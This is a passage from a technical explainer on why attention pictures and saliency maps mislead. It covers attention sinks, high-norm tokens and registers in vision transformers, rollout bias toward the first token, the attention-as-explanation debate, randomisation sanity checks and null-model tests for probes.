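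The watermark study shows that the bright logo in the horse-and-car map could not, on its own, establish what Lapuschkin and colleagues concluded about their network, though they may well have been right. In the cat-and-dog experiments, the drop in AUC from 0.92 to 0.79 clearly exposed the shortcut, and measuring that drop did not require a saliency map.

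## Known misreadings of attention pictures

An attention picture is usually accurate, because it plots weights that the network used. Readers misread it when they take a large weight to mean that a word or image patch is important to the model. Four patterns often lead to this mistake. In the table, a token is the content of one position, such as a word, a punctuation mark or an image patch.

| Pattern | Appearance | Failed assumption | Mimic | Action that tells them apart | Remedy and its cost |
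|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large weight, small contribution | Thick line to a comma or a common word | All tokens pass on equally long vectors | A word that determines the head's output | Multiply each weight by the length of its vector | Plot the products, which still ignore later layers |
| Attention sink | Vertical stripe at the first token or at punctuation | A head draws on a token for its content | A word whose meaning the model relies on | Put other text in front and see whether the stripe stays at the first position | Leave the sink out of the picture, which makes the other weights look larger than they are |
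| High-norm tokens | A few very bright patches on a plain background | A patch's token still describes that patch | A shortcut in the background | Compare the lengths of the tokens; black out the patch in the input | Register tokens, which clean the map but can make it less faithful |
| Rollout drift | Weight piles up at the start of the text | Information mixes in proportion to the averaged weights | A model that relies on the opening words | Repeat the calculation with equal weights everywhere | Correct for how many positions can see each token, which may also hide real influence from the opening words |

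Only rollout drift is strictly an artifact, because it comes from the calculation that produces the picture. The other patterns show real behaviour of the model.

### Large weights on short vectors

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output of an attention head at position $i$ as

$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j)$$

An attention picture shows only $\alpha_{ij}$, the attention weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$. It omits $f(x_j)$, the vector that position $j$ passes on (its value vector after the head's final transformation). Suppose one token has a weight of 0.90 and a vector of length 0.02, while another has a weight of 0.10 and a vector of length 1. The size of each contribution is the weight times the vector's length, so the first token contributes 0.018 and the second 0.10. The second contributes more than five times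 as much, but the picture shows the first with nine times the weight.

Kobayashi and colleagues fed 992 Wikipedia passages to BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. BERT gives large weights to commas, full stops and two artificial markers, one that opens the input and one that separates paragraphs. For these tokens, however, the product of the weight and the length of the vector it multiplies was generally small. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for the separator, so larger weights tended to go with shorter vectors. It was −0.34 for the opening marker, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens. This helps explain why the 2019 paper *What does BERT look at?* found that changing the large weights on separators did not affect the words BERT predicted.

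BERT gives common words less influence in a way that the attention weights don't show. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75), but rarity had almost no relation to attention weight (0.06). In a German-to-English translation model, multiplying each weight by the length of its vector matched words with their translations more accurately than using the weights alone.

The products are still an incomplete measure, because two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel each other, and later layers may not use what a head adds. A head's average weight can mislead in the same way as a single weight. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recounts earlier experiments in which the heads with the largest average weights were not necessarily the most important for the task. Heads that put large weights on neighbouring words were among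 the least important, while heads for rare words, with smaller weights, were essential.

### Stripes at the first token

An attention head's weights must add up to 1 even when no token is relevant to the head's function. If the head spread its weight evenly over 100 irrelevant tokens, it would add the average of their value vectors to the position it was updating. Training often produces a different solution, in which one token has a very short value vector and heads that find no relevant token put nearly all their weight on it, so they add little to the position. Researchers call such a token an **attention sink**. In models that generate text from left to right, the sink is usually the first token, which every later position can attend to.

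Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, counted the heads in Meta's Llama 3.1 models that gave the first token an average weight above 0.8. They found 46 per cent of the 1,024 heads in the smallest model did so, 73 per cent of the 5,120 in the middle one and 78 per cent of the 16,128 in the largest. A reader who opens a picture of a random head in the largest model will therefore see the first-token stripe about four times out of five.

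One head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B shows how an attention sink works. The head attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the marker that begins the text. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the marker the shortest, so the head makes a large change when it attends to the apostrophe and almost none when it attends to the marker.

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks also stop deep models from mixing tokens so much that the tokens become indistinguishable. When they changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt for Gemma, the effect spread much further through the text if the opening marker was removed. Removing the marker puts the model in an unfamiliar situation, so this result alone is weak evidence. But they also trained small models on texts of different lengths. As their argument predicts, sinks were almost absent in models trained on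 128-token texts and much more common in models trained on longer ones.

The stripe is real, and the model may depend on it heavily. In one small model that always had the marker at the start during training, about 91 per cent of heads had a sink there. Without the marker, the sinks disappeared and the model's prediction error (its loss) rose from 2.69 to 7.56. The marker has no meaning, but the model needs a place to put unused weight. Readers would therefore be wrong to conclude that the model ignores the marker or that the marker's meaning is important.

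A sink is easy to mistake for meaningful attention when it falls on an ordinary word. Models trained without an opening marker still formed sinks at the first token in about 65 per cent of heads. If a medical report begins with "Smoker", a stripe at that word may look like evidence that the model relies on smoking. Adding a neutral sentence before it should move a sink to the new first word, but a head that responds to smoking should still put weight on "Smoker".

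Attention sinks can also appear outside the first column. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes sinks in diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. These sinks move from round to round and often fall on blanks or white space, so a reader who has only learned to ignore the first token would misread them.

A sink can also be informative, like the shadow behind a gallstone. When a head puts heavy weight on a token with a very short vector, it is doing almost nothing at that position, so the reader can move on to another head.

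### Bright patches on plain backgrounds

In a vision transformer, the tokens are square patches of an image, plus a class token that summarises the whole image. The usual attention picture shows how much weight the class token gives each patch in the last layer, averaged over the heads.

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports a problem with DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images. Its predecessor, DINO, had worked well with a program that finds objects without labels, but DINOv2 gave disappointing results. DINOv2's attention pictures contained a few very bright patches, often on uniform background such as sky or a wall. The tokens of these patches were about ten times as long as the others, and are called **high-norm tokens** because "norm" is the mathematical term for length. They made up about 2 per cent of tokens and appeared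 around the middle layers, only after a third of the training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes.

Darcet and colleagues then tested what information a single token contained, by training a simple classifier on it.

| Task for the classifier | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch |
|---|---|---|
| Find the patch's position in the picture | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Identify the general class of object (ImageNet) | 65.8% | 69.0% |
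| Identify the type of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| Identify the type of car | 10.8% | 85.2% |

A high-norm token from a patch of sky carries little information about that patch and a great deal about the aircraft elsewhere in the picture. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model reuses patches with redundant content to store information about the whole image. The bright patch reflects this stored information, but a reader may mistake it for evidence of a shortcut, for example that the network recognises aircraft by the sky.

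To fix this, the team added **registers**, extra tokens that correspond to no part of the picture and that the model can use for storage. The high-norm patches disappeared after training with registers. One register was enough to clean the attention pictures, though the team used four. With DINOv2, the object-finding program's score rose from 35.3 to 55.4 on one standard test, and accuracy on ImageNet rose from 84.3 to 84.8 per cent. But the program's score with another model, OpenCLIP, fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1.

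#### When the patches appear and what produces them

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the experiments on more models, confirming the main observations but narrowing several claims. High-norm tokens also appeared in small models, and one small version of OpenCLIP had at least as many as a much larger version. Some bright patches in DINOv2-Large had tokens without unusually high norms, so measuring norms can miss some misleading patches. In one transformer with a pyramid-like design, the positions of high-norm tokens could be recovered perfectly from the tokens themselves, the opposite of what Darcet and colleagues had seen. Baxevanakis and colleagues consider the underlying cause still open.

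Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the immediate cause of the bright patches in OpenCLIP to fewer than ten neurons. By changing where these neurons were active, they could move the patches anywhere, even into the shape of a heart. Moving the activity to an extra, untrained token outside the picture cleaned the map without retraining and left ImageNet accuracy at 71.3 per cent. Switching the neurons off instead reduced accuracy by about 20 per cent. As with the marker in language models, the network needs the stored activity, but its location can be unrelated to the picture's content.

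#### Clean maps that leave out the registers

A clean map is more plausible, but it may be less faithful. In a model with registers, the class token's output has two parts:

$$o=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{patches}}a_i v_i+\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{registers}}a_j v_j$$

The attention picture shows only the patch weights $a_i$. If the registers take 0.8 of the weight and software rescales the remaining 0.2 to fill the colour range, a patch with a weight of 0.04 will appear to supply a fifth of the total.

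Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, tested four sizes of DINOv2 with registers. They made the last layer attend only to patches and compared the result with the normal output. The results almost matched in the two smaller models but diverged in the larger ones, and in the largest, the registers alone reproduced the output better than the patches did. For one picture with a clean map, the cosine similarity between the patch-based result and the full output was −0.0092, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Lappe and Giese note that not every picture gives such an extreme result. The test also covers only the last layer. The registers presumably gathered their information from patches in earlier layers, and the map does not show which patches those were.

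Registers may not remove the bias towards background either. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, measured how often the patch most similar to the class token lay inside the box around the main object. The figure was 42.7 per cent of pictures for a standard vision transformer, 41.5 per cent for one with registers, even though the high-norm tokens had gone, and 68.4 per cent for a convolutional network. People often display similarity to the class token in the same kind of picture as attention weight, but the two are different measures.

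Shi and colleagues then masked patches in the input. Removing more than half of them, starting with the most similar, did not reduce accuracy and sometimes raised it slightly, while removing the least similar ones sharply reduced it. Their explanation is that the network copies information about the object into the more numerous background tokens, which it learns to do because its labels describe whole pictures and its attention spans the whole picture. When they limited attention in a small model to nearby patches, the box score rose from 50.1 to 59.8 per cent, but classification accuracy fell from 72.3 to 63.9 per cent. So a network can rely heavily on background tokens without needing the background itself.

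#### Two functions behind the same stripe

When a head attends to a sink with a short value vector, it adds almost nothing to each position. Other sinks have value vectors of normal length, and the head then adds nearly the same vector to every position. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) calls the first kind a no-op and the second a broadcast. Both produce the same stripe in an attention picture. In the largest DINOv2 model, no-op sinks, whose value vectors were less than a fifth of the usual length, occurred mainly in the early and middle layers, and broadcast sinks mainly in the deeper layers.

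Setting a no-op sink's value vector to zero changed the final patch representations little, but zeroing a broadcast sink's vector changed them substantially. Replacing a broadcast sink's vector with one from a different picture had a much smaller effect than zeroing it. Broadcast sinks therefore seem to contribute largely the same content for every image, so a bright patch may influence the output without revealing anything about the particular image.

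Removing weight from a no-op sink was also disruptive, even though its vector was almost zero, because the head then has to put that weight on tokens that do contribute. In the earlier example, removing the token with a weight of 0.90 and rescaling would raise the other token's contribution from 0.10 to 1. A reader who saw the output change could wrongly conclude that the sink had carried important information.

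Fesser and colleagues also found that registers took over both functions instead of ending them. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, likewise describes registers as moving sinks to a controlled place. In another model, gating, which lets a head reduce its output directly, removed the no-op sinks (from 0.25 per image to none) but raised broadcast sinks from 0.09 to 3.80. Adding a separate route for shared information reduced broadcast sinks to 0.53. A design change can thus alter the picture considerably while the network still does the same work in another way.

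*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) removed sinks from image patches in models that combine vision and language. In models with full attention, the weight went back to the sink in the text rather than to the object in question. The attention map changed, but the answers stayed nearly the same. Someone who judged the repair by the map alone would have thought that the model now processed the picture differently.

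### Averaged heads and multiplied layers

A large model has too many attention heads to inspect one by one, so people often average them. Idle heads, which add almost nothing to the model's output, can then dominate the average. Suppose seven of eight heads put 0.90 of their attention on the first token and 0.01 on the subject of the sentence, while the eighth puts 0.05 on the first token and 0.90 on the subject. The average is about 0.79 for the first token and 0.12 for the subject. If the first token has a very short value vector, the brightest part of the picture comes mainly from idle heads.

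Layers create another difficulty. By the upper layers, each position already contains information from many others, so a weight on the position of "key" is not simply a weight on the word "key". Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. It averages the heads of each layer into a matrix $W_l$, and allows for the fact that a layer adds its result to what was already there:

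$$A_l=0.5\,W_l+0.5\,I,\qquad R=A_L A_{L-1}\cdots A_1$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents the part each position keeps, and $R$ gives the accumulated weight from each input token to each final position.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer model that predicted whether a missing verb was singular or plural. They replaced the words of 2,000 sentences one at a time and measured how much the prediction changed. The rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for the last layer's raw weights and 0.71 for rollout. Rollout was almost useless on a sentiment classifier, where its correlation with gradients was only 0.13, compared with 0.09 for the raw weights.

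Attention rollout assumes that all heads matter equally, that value vectors have equal lengths, and that half of each token passes through unchanged. It also leaves out the layers between the attention steps. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention weights propagate, not of how the model's internal states change.

In models that read from left to right, the multiplication adds a bias of its own. Consider three words and a model in which every position gives equal weight to all the words it can see. The first word can see only itself, the second sees two words and the third sees all three. For the last position, rollout gives the following result:

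| Layers | First word | Second word | Third word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| 6 | 73% | 18% | 9% |
| 12 | 94% | 5% | 1% |

After 12 layers, a rollout picture can suggest that a model relies almost entirely on the first token, even when the model has no preference for any token. This happens because later tokens pass weight back at every layer, while the first token has no earlier token to pass it to. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) proves that, for any fixed share given to attention, rollout weight concentrates entirely on the first token as the number of layers grows. Abnar and Zuidema had already warned of this bias and advised correcting for the number of positions that can attend to each token.

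The bias comes only partly from the picture, because real information also follows these paths. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves that under the same left-to-right rule, the context of each token converges towards the first token as layers accumulate, whatever the text. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) attributes attention sinks to this geometry, which favours early tokens before any training. That explanation seems too strong for the stripes in single heads, because Barbero and colleagues saw no sinks at the start of training, and almost none later in models trained on short texts. The geometry describes influence accumulated over layers, not the weights within one layer that a stripe shows.

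*AtMan* (2023) applied rollout to a generative model that takes pictures as input and found large false highlights at the last two image patches. It suggests the left-to-right rule as a possible cause, but that rule alone favours early positions, so learned weights probably contributed. It also notes that rollout ignores the model's output. Rollout therefore gives the same map for "cat" and "dog", and cannot show why the model chose one answer over the other.

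### The dispute over attention as explanation

The best-known argument about attention pictures comes from *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019). It examined recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text one word after another, on a range of language tasks. The attention weights were frequently uncorrelated with gradient-based measures of importance, although the two should agree if attention weights show which words matter. Jain and Wallace also found very different weights that gave equivalent predictions, which should not happen if a particular set of weights explains a prediction.

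The second result is unsurprising when different words have similar vectors. Suppose a film review contains "superb" and "excellent", and the network has nearly the same vector for both. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 then produce almost the same sum as weights of 0.1 and 0.9. In a recurrent network, the vector for a neutral word also contains information about its neighbours, so weight on that word can sometimes replace weight on "superb". The comparison with gradients is weaker evidence, because gradients can also miss an input that matters, and a disagreement doesn't show which measure is wrong.

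Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the answer depends on what one means by an explanation, and that a fair test must involve the whole model. Weights that researchers choose for one example may be weights that the network would never produce. They proposed four tests:

- Give every word the same weight. If the model does just as well, the task doesn't need attention and can't show whether attention explains anything.
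- Train the model several times from different random starting points, to see how much its weights vary anyway.
- Take the weights from a trained model and hold them fixed in a diagnostic model, to see whether they help it to make good predictions.
- Train a complete model to make the same predictions with different weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter did find misleading weights in the last test, but these performed poorly when held fixed in the diagnostic model. The misleading weights therefore lacked useful information about the words, which the original weights contained. This undermines the claim that attention weights are arbitrary, but it does not show that any particular picture is faithful. Wiegreffe and Pinter claimed only that the earlier work had not disproved the usefulness of attention. The two papers are compatible if a model's weights can be informative about the task even when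 other weights would produce the same answer.

Researchers now tend to test whether attention weights are faithful for each model and task. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) describes the original claim as refined rather than overturned. It compared a fake-speech detector's attention weights with the effect of interventions. The correlation was 0.62 (p = 0.03) for replayed recordings. For computer-generated speech, the same attention mechanism had a correlation of −0.28 (p = 0.35), which gave no grounds for trusting the weights. The maps were numerically stable in both cases, so stability did not show that a map was faithful.

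*CVTA* (2026), a paper on predicting irregular measurements over time, is more favourable to attention weights. It set the weights of the three most attended variables to zero, rescaled the rest, and measured the change in error, then did the same for the three least attended. Removing the least attended variables had almost no effect, and the paper concludes that its weights are faithful. Part of that result follows from arithmetic, because removing a weight near zero changes little unless its vector is very long. Removing the largest weights is a harder test, but rescaling can make a sink look important, as it did in the vision transformers.

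### Captions that hedge

Some authors now limit what they claim for an attention picture. Baggett, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Is Not All You Need for Diffraction*, trained transformers to identify the symmetry of crystals from X-ray patterns, which are curves with peaks. Experts pay attention to missing peaks as well as visible ones. The attention maps in the supplement have heavy weights on small peaks as well as tall ones, which would fit a model that has learned to use this evidence. But the supplement describes the maps as "useful as qualitative diagnostics" and "not direct proofs of mechanism", and treats these early maps as only suggestive because they do not come from the final model.

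For a later version of the model, Baggett and colleagues compared three correct predictions with three mistakes. The mistakes had slightly more weight in the gaps between peaks, but the researchers drew no firm conclusion from six cases. They were less careful in their main text, where they made a claim about mechanism by writing that one part of the training "forces" the network to attend to weak and missing peaks.

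Other papers do not hedge. *ViT-5* (2026), which presents a vision transformer with four registers as standard, takes its clearer attention pictures as a sign of better spatial understanding. *DEX-AR* (2026) warns that high-norm tokens mislead explanation methods based on attention, but then supports its own gradient-based alternative with side-by-side pictures in which the bright background patches are gone. Lappe and Giese found that in the largest DINOv2 model, the map also looked better after the registers had taken over much of the processing, so a better-looking picture is not enough evidence.

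## Testing a suspicious picture before interpreting it

A reader who doubts a saliency map or an attention picture can check it in eight steps, ordered roughly from least to most demanding. How many steps to take depends on what the reader wants to prove with the picture.

| Step | Suggests an artifact | Suggests a real finding | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | The claim concerns something the picture doesn't plot | The picture plots what the claim is about | Whether the claim is true |
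| 2. Look for known patterns | The picture matches a catalogue entry, and the conditions for that artifact hold | No entry fits | Artifacts that nobody has described yet |
| 3. Randomise the weights | The map stays much the same | The map changes substantially | Whether the original map is correct, since noise changes too |
| 4. Shuffle the labels and retrain | The map stays much the same | The map changes substantially | Whether the original map is correct, for the same reason |
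| 5. Apply an edge filter | The filter gives almost the same picture | The map marks one object and skips another with equally sharp edges | Whether the network itself relies on outlines |
| 6. Shift the input or change the baseline | The pattern stays fixed to the frame or follows the baseline colour | The pattern moves with the content and survives several baselines | Whether the network uses the marked part |
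| 7. Remove or alter the marked part | The output changes no more than after the same change to an unmarked part | The output changes much more | Which property of the part matters, and how the network uses it |
| 8. Intervene inside the network | The output does not change as the claim predicts | It does, and the same change elsewhere has no such effect | Whether other components do the same job |

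### The claim and the known patterns

It helps to write down the claim, and a result that would count against it, before any test. Okolo and colleagues, for example, claimed that their network relied on the lungs and not on where the images came from. Blacking out the lungs could test the first half, but no heat map could support the second, because the source of an X-ray also affects how the lungs look. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists this mismatch, measuring one quantity and making a claim about another, among four common failures in research on how networks work.

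The number of steps needed also depends on how the claim is worded. "The output is sensitive to this region" needs step 7, while "The model uses this attention head to determine whether the subject is plural" needs step 8 because it is a claim about mechanism.

The next step is to compare the picture with the catalogue. A match is stronger evidence of an artifact if the network and software meet the conditions for it. A grid, for instance, needs layers that skip or pool pixels. Finding no match is weak reassurance, because the watermark experiments on cats and dogs produced nearly the same maps for networks with and without the shortcut.

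### Random weights and shuffled labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two randomisation tests. The first replaces a network's learned weights with random numbers. If a map stays the same afterwards, it can't show what the network learned. The researchers ran this test on Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, randomising its weights in 17 stages from the output layer back to the input. After each stage they recomputed the maps and measured their similarity to the originals. They also randomised one layer at a time, and repeated the work on small networks that recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing.

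For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network until it got more than 95 per cent of them right. This network has memorised arbitrary answers and can only guess on new pictures. Their example is a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If a scan's map looks the same for this network as for one trained on the real diagnoses, the map explains nothing about the relation between scan and diagnosis. This test is more demanding because it needs the training data and a second round of training.

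| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Changed | Changed |
| Grad-CAM | Changed | Changed, with more scattered patches |
| Guided backpropagation | No change | Some change, but still marked most of the digit |
| Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input | Same outline, different signs | Same outline, different signs |

Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by one from guided backpropagation, also failed the test with random weights.

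Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input gave a mixed result because they multiply slopes by pixel values. For example, if four pixels have brightness 0, 0, 0.9 and 1, slopes of 0.3, −0.2, 0.5 and 0.4 from a trained network give products of 0, 0, 0.45 and 0.4. Random slopes of −0.4, 0.6, −0.5 and 0.3 give 0, 0, −0.45 and 0.3. If the map displays absolute values, both cases show a bright shape on the same dark background, even though the third pixel counts against the class in the random case. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found the same effect with shuffled labels. Maps from versions of the methods that multiply by the input kept the input's structure, while maps from versions without this step looked random. A reader should therefore compare signed scores where the method provides them.

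*FedXCrop* (2026), a paper on recognising crop diseases, used the weights test to compare Grad-CAM with SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of a picture, on 40 pictures from four apple classes. When only the final classifier was randomised, the rank correlation with the original map was 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad's correlation was 0.81 when the last block of features was randomised too, and fell to 0.32 only when the randomisation went deeper. SmoothGrad had scored better than Grad-CAM at pointing to diseased spots, but according to the paper, much of what SmoothGrad's maps show comes from simple image structure, regardless of what the classifier has learned.

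Control maps make the correlations from a randomisation test easier to interpret. *READ* (2026), a paper on video classifiers, included one map that always marks the centre and one random map. Neither depends on the network, so both kept a correlation of 1.00 after randomisation, the score of a map that fails the test completely. *READ* also checked whether the map changed when the requested class changed.

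Passing both tests is only a minimum requirement, since *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that a method can pass them and still be uninformative for the task. The tests also examine a method on a particular network rather than a single picture, so Integrated Gradients with a black baseline would leave black areas blank however well it did on them.

### Disputes over the randomisation tests

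Critics accept that an explanation should depend on the network, but they object to the task, similarity measure and order of randomisation that Adebayo and colleagues used to test this.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its picture. A random network may respond to the digit and a trained network should, so their maps may be similar because both are right. They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map differs from the outline of everything visible. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise which pictures were incomplete. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Maps from random networks covered both photographs. After training, maps from both guided backpropagation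 and the plain gradient covered only the espresso.

Guided backpropagation maps therefore do depend on the network in some tasks. Yona and Greenfeld present example maps rather than similarity scores, and their result doesn't overturn Nie and colleagues' finding that the method redraws its input when the weights are random. If a map looks the same with random weights, it is no evidence of what the network learned. But Yona and Greenfeld's result means that the cause may be a picture that contains only one object, rather than the method. A composite of two pictures can help to show which is at fault.

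Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that noise passes the test. One popular measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares two maps patch by patch and contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two patches, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ is a small constant. For identical patches the factor is 1. For unrelated noise the covariance is 0, so with variances of 0.04 and a constant of 0.001 the factor is about 0.01. A method that produced fresh noise for every network would get an almost perfect score. Plain gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may explain part of their success. (The random map in *READ* failed because it was evidently the same map each time.)

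Even in the original experiments, whether a method passed depended on the similarity measure. Adebayo and colleagues counted Grad-CAM as a pass, although by SSIM its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar as those of the two methods that failed.

Other measures err in the opposite direction. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) presents a vision transformer with a built-in explanation map. When it randomised all the weights, the new map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, but the brightest tenth of the two maps overlapped by 0.109, where chance would give 0.10. Cosine similarity can be high because all the values are positive and close together. For example, maps with the values (1.0, 1.2, 0.8) and (1.2, 0.8, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.96 but a rank correlation of −0.5. It is safer to report two measures of different kinds, as *Playing the network backward* (2026) does with a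 rank correlation and a comparison of local edge directions.

Adebayo and colleagues randomised the layers starting at the output, and this order matters because it leaves the lower layers intact at first. Anything those layers filter out, such as a smooth lake surface, stays irrelevant to the layers above. Strong signals also tend to stay strong. Suppose one group of inputs to a neuron is ten times as active as another group of the same size. Binder and colleagues proved that, once the weights are random, the weaker group has only about a 3 per cent chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger one. Some networks, such as ResNet-34, also have skip connections, which copy a signal past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, its class scores remained strongly correlated with the originals. A faithful map should also have stayed similar,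 and the test would have penalised it for that.

They conclude that the test can show whether randomisation has an effect, but cannot rank the methods that pass. They also replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each picture with blurred copies and measured how far the network's prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. However, guided backpropagation might still be merely tracing the edges of the main object, because blurring destroys edges and a method that only traced them might also do well.

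Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. One version starts at the input and averages the maps of 50 noisy copies of a picture before comparing them, which removes some of the advantage of noisy methods. The other randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more disordered the map becomes:

$$q=\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

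Here $e$ is the original map, $\hat e$ is the map from the random network, and $\xi$ is the entropy of the scores, which measures how widely they spread over different values. Under this version guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient, the reverse of the 2018 result. Every method's map changed to some extent, so all the methods would pass a simple pass-or-fail test.

The repaired tests also have problems. Hedström and colleagues included a purely random map as the lower limit, but it did not always come last. On their reliability scale, where 1 is perfect, the original and repaired tests all scored between about 0.52 and 0.74. If any change counts as a pass, the test excludes almost nothing. A reader therefore needs to decide beforehand how much change to require, and control maps like those in *READ* can at least mark one end of the range.

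### Edge filters, shifts and baselines

Adebayo and colleagues found that the output of an edge filter, which involves no network, closely resembled some saliency maps, and showed how an untrained network can produce such a picture even with the plain gradient. Suppose the network has one filter, three pixels wide and three high, with weights $w_{kl}$, and adds up its responses after a ReLU. The gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is

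$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1}a_{i+k,\,j+l}\,w_{kl}$$

where $a$ is 1 if the filter responds at that position and 0 if it doesn't. In a uniform area, the filter responds everywhere or nowhere, so all pixels get the same value. Near an edge it responds at some positions and not at others, the sum changes, and an outline appears.

The reader runs the edge filter on the same picture and measures how similar its output is to the saliency map. High similarity weakens the map as evidence, though the network may in fact rely on outlines. A picture with several sharp objects is more informative. If the map marks the espresso but not an equally sharp baboon, edges alone can't explain the map.

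Shifting the image or changing the baseline tests for the specific artifacts in the catalogue. These tests work best when the reader predicts the result first, for example that a grid in the map will stay fixed when the image moves. The reader should also confirm that the network's output stayed the same. If the shift changed the class score, a different map may accurately reflect a different decision. A new baseline always changes the comparison that the map describes, so a difference between maps made with two baselines doesn't prove that either is wrong.

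### Removing or altering the marked part

Unlike the earlier steps, which examine the picture, Step 7 examines the network by changing the input and measuring the output. The experiments on grids applied the same method to whole maps, removing or restoring pixels in order of saliency.

Comparison with a control is often enough to test a single claim. The reader covers the marked part, then covers an unmarked part of the same size and similar texture, and compares how far the class score drops each time. If covering a watermark lowers the score for "dog" by 0.30 and covering a similar patch of grass lowers it by 0.28, the map has not identified anything special. A drop of only 0.02 for the grass would support the map.

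The choice of cover can affect the result. A black square adds sharp edges that the network may never have seen in training. A blurred patch preserves the average colour, so it may leave the cue the network uses in place. Binder and colleagues, who recommend such tests, acknowledge that altered pictures are partly implausible and that different alterations give different measurements. Trying two kinds of cover shows whether the result depends on the choice.

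If covering a region causes a large drop in the network's score, the reader can find out which property of the region matters by changing one at a time, for example the contrast of the lungs but not their shape. The reader can also add a cue. If pasting a watermark onto pictures of cats makes the network answer "dog", the watermark is probably a shortcut and not just a distraction. A small drop is harder to interpret. If the same watermark appears in two corners, covering one may change nothing, even though the network relies on the watermark.

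### Null models and the dead salmon

A claim about mechanism needs evidence from inside the network, but that evidence can also be an artifact. In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Under the standard analysis of the time, activity in parts of its brain appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had deliberately made a common mistake, testing many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. At a threshold of 5 per cent, for example, about one test in 20 gives a positive result on pure noise.

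*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration with a BERT network whose weights are random. It feeds the network 300 sentences from film reviews and looks for internal activity that correlates with whether a review is positive. Without a correction for the number of tests, several correlations appear significant. A **probe**, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activity, also predicts the sentiment better than guessing.

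Correcting for multiple tests removes the false correlations, as the paper says, but the probe is harder to interpret because its success is real. Even random layers preserve some information about the words, and a probe can learn that "superb" tends to appear in positive reviews. Its success therefore doesn't show that BERT had computed the sentiment.

The remedy is a **null model**, a version of the network that cannot contain the mechanism in question. The researcher runs the same analysis on the real network and on $B$ null models, and computes

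$$\hat p=\frac{1+n}{B+1}$$

where $n$ is the number of null models that score at least as well as the real network. If 3 of 100 do so, $\hat p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty null models are just enough to reach the usual threshold of 0.05, since the smallest possible value is then 1/21.

The paper applied this test to three probing tasks, with 100 null models for each:

| What the probe predicts | Without null models | With null models |
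|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review (BERT) | All layers far better than guessing | No layer distinguishable from random networks |
| Parts of speech (BERT) | Accuracy highest in the middle layers | Only the middle layers better, by a much smaller margin |
| Location of a named place (Pythia-160M) | All layers far better than guessing | Final layers clearly better |

For places, the null models kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers the model starts with for each word. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in the coordinates. Adding random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent, and the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. So the model learned something about geography in its layers, but far less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

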